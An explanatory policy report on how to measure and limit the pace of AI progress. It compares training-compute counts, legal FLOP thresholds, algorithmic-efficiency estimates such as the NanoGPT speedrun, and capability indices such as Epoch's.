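Releases and spending can still rule out some claims. A release sets a lower bound on the frontier. Since 17 November 2026, the best AI system in the world has been at least as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone could disprove a company's claim that its best internal model was weaker than one it was already selling.

A company's spending on compute sets an upper limit on what it could have spent on computing for training. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the computing for its training runs in those six months cannot have cost more than that. The limit is loose because the money also paid for experiments, internal use and serving customers, but an inspector could check a company's declared training costs against it. Large orders for future capacity also give outsiders a year or more of warning that a company may be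 able to train much larger models.

The bound is only as reliable as the company accounts behind it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic was set to become the first standalone frontier developer to list its shares, while OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027. Google's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly listed for years, but it reports much of its AI research within a broader category called "Alphabet-level activities". That category lost $7.66 billion in the third quarter, The Business Times reports, and Alphabet said only that the loss "primarily" reflected AI research and development.

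## Training compute as a measure

A company's spending on compute gives only a loose upper bound on the size of its training runs, but lawmakers can also base rules on the number of operations used in training. The EU, California and New York all use this number to decide which models their AI laws cover, and a limit on pace could use their counting rules.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

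One method starts from the model's design. To process a token, a model uses each of its parameters (another name for its weights) in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues therefore multiply the cost of the model's own prediction by three, which gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

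training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose training takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A token counts each time it is used in training, including repeats.

The other method starts from the hardware:

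training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips actually reach. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

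The first method gives developers a good estimate of pretraining compute because they know their model's size and number of training tokens, but outsiders often have to guess both. The second method depends heavily on utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining, so even someone who knew the chips and dates exactly could be wrong by a factor of more than two. Utilisation is harder still to estimate for reinforcement learning, where they assume 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

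Outsiders rarely know exactly how many chips a training run used or how long it lasted. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The high figures imply 4.6 times as much compute as the low ones, before accounting for uncertainty about utilisation. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o ranges from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is a hundred times its low one.

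The first formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. With about 15 trillion pretraining tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the model's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's threshold.

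Estimates of training compute also depend on numerical precision, because chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers, so an estimate that assumes the wrong format can be off by about half. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This rule is simple, but under a ceiling on FLOP it would give companies a reason to return to higher precision, where each counted operation does more.

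### The case for counting compute

Supporters value compute partly because it is easy to count. The Commission notes that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now.

Developers also know a model's training compute early. A large run needs chips reserved in advance, so, according to the EU's AI Act, a developer can tell before training ends whether its model will cross a threshold. The Commission asks developers to estimate the compute before the large pretraining run starts.

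The third argument comes from Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They argue that governments could verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. Inspectors can look for buildings full of chips more easily than for a new idea. But chips are scarce only in relative terms. Second Thoughts reports that the world's supply of AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and mid-2026. Scher and his co-authors also concede that better algorithms would keep making AI more capable even if compute stayed fixed, so their plan restricts some research as well as large training runs.

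Training compute can measure pace only if it also rises in step with the ability of the best models, and recently it has tracked that ability poorly.

### The thresholds in law

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross this threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest the classification, but must show that the model is not among the most advanced. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, fines can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, and the EU's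 full enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

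None of these laws caps training compute. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on more duties but can keep training, and it needs no permission to make its next model ten times larger.

A fixed compute threshold also falls further behind the largest models each year. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the gap between the EU's threshold and the American ones equals about 19 months of growth. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal rules for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and could burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's proposal would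 exempt companies unless they earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would protect small companies for now, but the compute threshold would still become less able to distinguish frontier models from others.

### What belongs in the total

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the usual convention, which is to count the operations needed to train the final version of a model. This count was a reasonable summary when nearly all the operations went into pretraining. Its meaning is less clear for a model that also learns from its own attempts or from text that another model wrote.

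The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Later training by the same developer counts toward the same model, even after release.

The Commission does not count compute used for tests that only diagnose the model, experiments that help only through what people learn from them, or failed attempts at generating data. It also does not count compute used to train the parent model in distillation, or auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which it uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes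 to changes in the parameters.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters and is pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer uses another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, 1 × 10²⁵ for running a larger "teacher" model to generate private training data, and 8 × 10²⁵ for experiments.

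| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU line)? | Above 10²⁶ (California and New York line)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's data | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same, plus experiments | 1.26 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

If only the researchers learned from the experiments, the Commission's rules give the total in the third row. All four rules put the model above the EU's line, but only a rule that includes experiments puts it above 10²⁶ FLOP. If every figure were a third as large, the choice of rule would instead decide whether the model crossed the EU's line. Pretraining alone would take 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the line, and reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it.

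Estimation error adds to the problem. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a reported total of 1.26 × 10²⁶ could mean anything from about 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²⁶. The total in the last row could therefore be above or below the American threshold.

Experiments can use most of the compute that goes into developing models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generated data, basic research and unreleased models. The same method puts the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public.

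These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If, for illustration, final runs reached 35 per cent utilisation and everything else 15 per cent, final runs with a tenth of the spending would account for about a fifth of the FLOP. OpenAI's split may also have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

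A law meant to identify powerful models can reasonably exclude the compute used in experiments. One experiment may help five later models or none, so adding its compute to one model's total does little to measure what that model can do. But researchers use experiments to find the methods that make the next model better, so a limit on pace that covered only final training runs would leave most of that work unrestricted.

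### GPT-5 and the smaller final run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest known case of a better model trained with less compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, while outperforming it on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

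Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Until recently, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models let them gain far more from post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. The saving varies with the test, and Epoch based its estimate on limited data.

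OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company could manage under pressure from its rivals.

The pace measured in this episode depends on which compute is counted. OpenAI's training compute fell if only the final run counts, but it probably rose if all research compute does, since Epoch puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A regulator tracking only final runs would have seen the company scaling back while its best model improved.

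GPT-5 fit a wider pattern. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Meanwhile, the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, a rate that would make them about 56 times larger over the same period. Some of these runs produced models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that did not clearly beat competitors' best models.

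Epoch expected the break in the link between training compute and ability to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further increases would then noticeably raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. If so, the link may have strengthened again, but it could weaken the next time training methods change.

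### Computation at the time of use

A reasoning model uses extra compute each time someone runs it, which offsets part of the compute saved in training. It works through problems in writing, which lets it break them into parts, check its work and abandon a bad approach. For each token it processes, it performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter.

The hypothetical model above would need about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate each token. A direct answer of 500 tokens would use 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 100 times as much. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, even though the model's training compute is the same for both, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP plus post-training.

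A user can also run the model several times and keep the best result. Suppose it solves a programming task in 20 per cent of attempts, each attempt is independent, and an automatic test recognises a correct solution. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Gains are smaller when attempts fail for the same reason, or when nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

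A product's ability can fall in the same way. Second Thoughts reports that botched attempts to free up computing capacity at Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, "dumber" on at least three occasions, once for over a month. These drops could not have shown up in the training compute of the product's models, which measures only the computation already used to train them.

Running a model over its lifetime can take more computation than pretraining it did. Pretraining takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token and running the model takes 2, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in pretraining, or 60 trillion in this example. A company could use much of that computation for its own research. The Commission's rules would count this research computation only if it contributed to training, for example by producing private data for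 the next model. To cover the rest, a limit would need a separate count of the computation used to run models, broken down by purpose.

### The five test cases

Training compute can fall even as training methods improve. If the developer in the example matches its old results with a tenth of the compute, pretraining drops from 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model is just as capable. If the developer then uses the original amount of compute with the new method, the measure returns to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as for the original model, even though the new model is more capable.

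Training compute captures improvements in post-training but understates them. In Epoch's illustration, $2 million of post-training made up for $180 million of pretraining. A rule could give post-training more weight, but that weight would have to be re-estimated whenever the methods changed.

A wasted run looks like rapid progress if the measure is the size of the largest run, unless the count covers only released models.

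Training compute has an advantage over release dates for models kept in-house, because the developer can report it before the model exists. Whether the developer must report it depends on the law. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A limit aimed at AI that helps to build its successor would have to cover those models.

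A copied model is the hardest case for a company-by-company limit. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and Claude used 200 billion active parameters, both invented figures, generating them would have taken only about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Counting the original model's training as well would bring the total closer to the compute behind the copy's abilities. But the copy's developer does not know that number, and several companies that copied the same model would each report the same original training run.

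## Why the same hardware yields different results

OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The difference comes from better methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less compute for a given result. A ceiling on training compute doesn't stop this, so how long the ceiling stays useful depends on how fast efficiency rises.

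### A race on eight chips

The cleanest public evidence of rising efficiency comes from a competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants race to train a small language model, with about 124 million active parameters, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. Since the chips, the data and the target stay the same, any time saved comes from the way contestants train the model.

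*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the speedrun's starting point, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's code from early 2024, took the equivalent of 45 minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 recorded steps cut this to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026 as part of a course, a gain of 0.6 seconds.

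Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that better use of the chips gave only about a 1.1-fold speedup. Anyone who tracked only the FLOP of the record runs would therefore have seen it fall about thirtyfold, while the resulting model stayed just as good.

The speed of progress depends on the period measured. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 in about eight months, a 15-fold gain. The next 16 months, from 3 minutes to 81.2 seconds, brought a 2.2-fold gain, or about 1.8-fold a year. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, four of which credit an AI agent alongside a person. It found that the first 20 mostly applied or adapted methods that other researchers had already published. In one of the simplest, a contestant switched to a newly released software tool called FlexAttention and gained 30 per cent.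 The total speedup by the 77th record was 31-fold. Imported ideas accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ones for 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun for only 1.6 (these factors multiply).

### Where the gains come from

A model's architecture is the layout of its calculations. Until 2017 many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, can use all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both and found that LSTMs needed between 7.9 and 29 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss, depending on the target loss.

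The researchers also removed newer components from the transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together delivered only 7.9-fold because their benefits overlap. Multiplying published gains therefore exaggerates progress.

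The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The third speedrun record introduced a new one, Muon, which developers later used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models.

Better data probably matters more than either, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while replacing the recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve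 a model.

"Better" here partly means better suited to the test. The Pile, a newer collection that includes patents and parliamentary proceedings, did worse than the 2019 text, perhaps because the test consisted of fairly easy questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. Strict filtering can hurt those models by leaving so little text that the developer has to repeat it.

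Developers can also generate new data. For example, a model might write many solutions to a maths problem, and a program could keep only those with the right answer. Epoch AI mentions the Phi series as an example of how capable a model can become with generated text and little compute. Patel and Han did not test generated text and consider it an open question how well it can extend the stock of human writing.

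Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", has a clearer measured effect. Ordinary text shows a model only which word came next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent and Sydney 6 per cent, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. A developer who cannot see a rival model's probabilities can still train on its written answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the student's training counts, but training both models took 3 per cent more compute than training the teacher alone.

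Post-training can add further gains of similar size. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single new post-training technique usually improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. But developers publish too little about the compute they use at this stage for anyone to work out a reliable yearly rate.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the size of a training run and the quality of its methods in one number:

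effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year

If a developer needs only a tenth as much compute as in 2023 to get the same result, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms. Companies report how much their methods have improved even less often than they report how many FLOP they used, so analysts have to infer the improvement from finished models.

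One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a test score and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it over time. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this for models released from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using a capability index that averages ten tests. Across the scores he examined, the median fall in the compute needed was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold.

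Other analysts fit an equation that links compute, ability and time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the methods were the same and the compute varied, and the average k was 0.168. They then found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the best models. To keep capability constant while b rises by that much, compute can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

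The answer is very sensitive to k. If extra compute does little to improve capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 family alone implies a 4-fold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. Including statistical error, the range is from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold.

An earlier study led by Anson Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared hundreds of models published between 2012 and 2023 and put the gain at about 3-fold a year. That was the standard figure for years. Epoch AI describes a serious objection to it. The study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this could make the estimated rate much higher or as much as nine times lower.

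| Source | What it covers | How it estimates the gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Equation fitted to published models | About 3× (1.5–64×, recalculated on newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, best models, without distilled ones | Equation fitted to a capability index | About 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025, including post-training | Least compute at each score | 16–60× |
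| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly architecture and scaling, 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated to large runs | About 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data together, 2019–2025 | Small experiments | About 1.6× |

### Why the estimates disagree

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an old result, which is easier than reaching a new one. Someone trying to match last year's best model knows that the goal is possible, can often read how others got there, and may be able to distil the model itself. A developer at the frontier has none of these advantages. Progress in the speedrun was likewise very fast while contestants still had published methods to import, and much slower afterwards.

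Scher's yearly gains also vary widely between score levels, from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that this variation made the method unreliable, and attributed the results to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, in which huge amounts of compute had made up for poor methods. Scher reran the numbers without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that these models caused the results. The commenter still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, but agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress. Scher expected a gain of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

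Some of the apparent saving also comes from moving compute from training to use, because reasoning models need more compute for each answer. Another commenter noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on Scher's index without reasoning and about 50 with it.

The size of the training run matters too. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Extended to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, their results imply a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. "Chinchilla" scaling, a better way to divide a large budget between model size and data, contributed a further 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements they included came to 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold over eleven years. The first two, whose benefits depend on the size of the run, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer working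 with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold in the same period.

A yearly rate of efficiency gain depends on the reference model. Suppose a developer switches to transformers once and then makes each model larger than the last. Measured against LSTMs, its efficiency appears to rise every year, although nobody has found a better method since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which one series of models gains 63 per cent a year against LSTMs and nothing against ordinary transformers. A regulator would therefore have to specify both the reference model and the reference year.

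The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates to frontier budgets from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI calls that extrapolation heroic. Epoch's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

Even a perfect measure of efficiency would miss some progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They warned that this might greatly understate progress, because it counts only savings on tasks that AI systems could already do. Reaching a new ability with the old methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute.

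### The falling cap

Suppose a law caps every training run at a fixed number of FLOP. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after log 10 / log g years a capped run will achieve what would have taken ten times as many FLOP at the start.

To hold effective compute steady, the cap would have to fall by a factor of g every year. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a fixed cap is worth ten times as much | Falling cap after one year | Falling cap after three years |
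|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60× | Just under 7 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

If the cap fell 3-fold a year, it would drop below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in a little over two years. If it fell 60-fold a year, it would be far below the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP by the third year. A cap that low would cover universities and small companies that nobody had meant to restrict.

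An error in g compounds every year. If the law assumes a 3-fold annual rate and the true rate is 6-fold, effective compute doubles each year and reaches eight times the intended level after three years. If the two rates are reversed, it falls to an eighth of the intended level over the same period. Both rates are well within the published ranges, and a regulator would learn of the mistake only after developers had trained and tested new models.

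Which rate applies also depends on where the cap starts. If it is well below the largest existing models, developers can distil those models and use what is already known about them, so progress under the cap could be close to the catch-up rate. Once capped models match the old frontier, developers would have to find new methods, and the slower rates would become more relevant.

A fixed cap on compute would still slow progress. Ho and his co-authors found that the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that with compute held constant, better methods would have delivered about 0.3 points a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, a fixed cap would remove a little less than half of the yearly progress.

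### Does less compute slow the search for methods?

These calculations assume that a cap leaves g unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues doubt this. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large runs, a limit on compute makes those methods harder to find as well as less useful. University of Chicago researchers came to a similar view in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, after reviewing past work and running some small tests. They found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

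The speedrun is evidence on the other side, because Muon came from this contest, which uses eight chips for a few minutes at a time, and still worked in models at least hundreds of times larger. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that fail. People's time is the scarce resource there. Researchers can also test many improvements to data on small models, which matters if data accounts for most of the gains. Epoch AI points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

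How much a cap slows the search for new methods depends mostly on what the cap covers. A limit on the size of each run lets a company use the rest of its chips for experiments just below the limit, which might even speed up the search. A limit on a company's total research compute would be much more likely to slow it.

The effect of a cap also depends on its level. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that, at 2023 budgets, the switch to transformers would have been worth hundreds of times more compute even if no run had ever grown larger. A cap near today's frontier would likewise let a company get the full benefit of the next such discovery. Only a cap that restricted companies to much smaller runs would reduce that benefit. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 20-fold gain over eleven years, or about 1.3-fold a year, which shows how far the rate might drop. The argument that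 a cap slows the search therefore gives reason to expect g to fall under a strict limit, but nobody has measured by how much, and a regulator could not safely count on it when setting the cap.

### The five test cases

Effective compute accounts well for better methods, as it was designed to do. If a developer gets the old result with a tenth of the FLOP, the tenfold gain in efficiency offsets the drop in FLOP, and effective compute stays the same. If the developer then uses its full compute budget with the new method, effective compute rises tenfold. But someone must first measure the gain, and a method that helps more in large runs has a different gain at every size.

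Better post-training should also raise the measure, but most published rates mainly cover pretraining, so a regulator who used them would miss much of what has improved recent models. The developer of a model kept in-house could work out the figure from its own experiments, but outsiders wouldn't know how many FLOP or which methods it used.

A distilled model gets a high reading despite its small training run because its apparent efficiency is high. That is the right result for a limit on each company. But the gain comes from the teacher model, and Epoch AI warns that distillation does not let a developer's largest training run reach a higher ability than before. If analysts include distilled models when they estimate g and then apply that estimate to the frontier, they will overestimate progress there. Ho et al. excluded distilled models from their estimate.

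A wasted training run is the hardest case. If the developer multiplies its FLOP by the industry's usual efficiency gain, the failed model counts as a great advance. An inspector could avoid this by testing the finished model and estimating how much compute would normally produce its level of ability. The failed run would then correctly show no progress. But this method requires a reliable capability score, and an inspector who had one could limit that score directly.

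## Capability tests and indices

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while spending and compute figures describe the resources used to build it. In a capability test, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Any one test covers only a narrow range of ability, so analysts combine many tests into a single scale to follow progress over several years.

### How many tests become one number

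Epoch AI compares its Capabilities Index to the rating system in chess, where players and puzzles can both have ratings. Each model has one number for its ability, and each test has one for its difficulty. A further number, the test's slope, describes how sharply scores rise as a model's ability passes the difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes.

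| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Analysts use the formula in reverse to estimate a new model's ability from its test scores. Suppose the model scores 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 65 per cent on WeirdML. The first score implies an ability of about 150 and the second about 153. The ARC-AGI score gets more weight because it changes more than the WeirdML score for a small difference in ability. If both tests were equally noisy, the combined estimate would be a little above 150.

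Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on its capabilities index represents, in theory, as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150. A speed limit needs a scale with equal steps like these. But the equal steps depend on the assumption that scores on every test, from chess puzzles to programming, follow the same S-shaped curve, and the data are too sparse to rule out other shapes. A single number also hides uneven ability. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field, which could be a dangerous one.

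### How fast the index has risen

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, so the earlier one was about 8. The change seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that these models learn most easily from tasks whose answers a program can check, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

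The rate has changed little since then. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap is weak evidence of another acceleration.

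Epoch's recalculations also change old scores slightly. For example, o1 has 142.3 points in one table and 142.7 in a later one. These shifts hardly affect a trend over several years, but they could decide whether a company has broken a rule. If recalculation lowers last year's best score by half a point and raises this year's by the same amount, a rise of 11.5 points becomes 12.5, which exceeds a limit of 12. A regulator could avoid this by freezing the set of tests, but within a few years the best models would score close to the maximum on all of them.

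The choice of tests also affects which company appears to be ahead. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on Epoch's index, but Fable led by three points on another index from the company Artificial Analysis (Zvi, *AI #195*).

### Ability measured in hours

METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than that.

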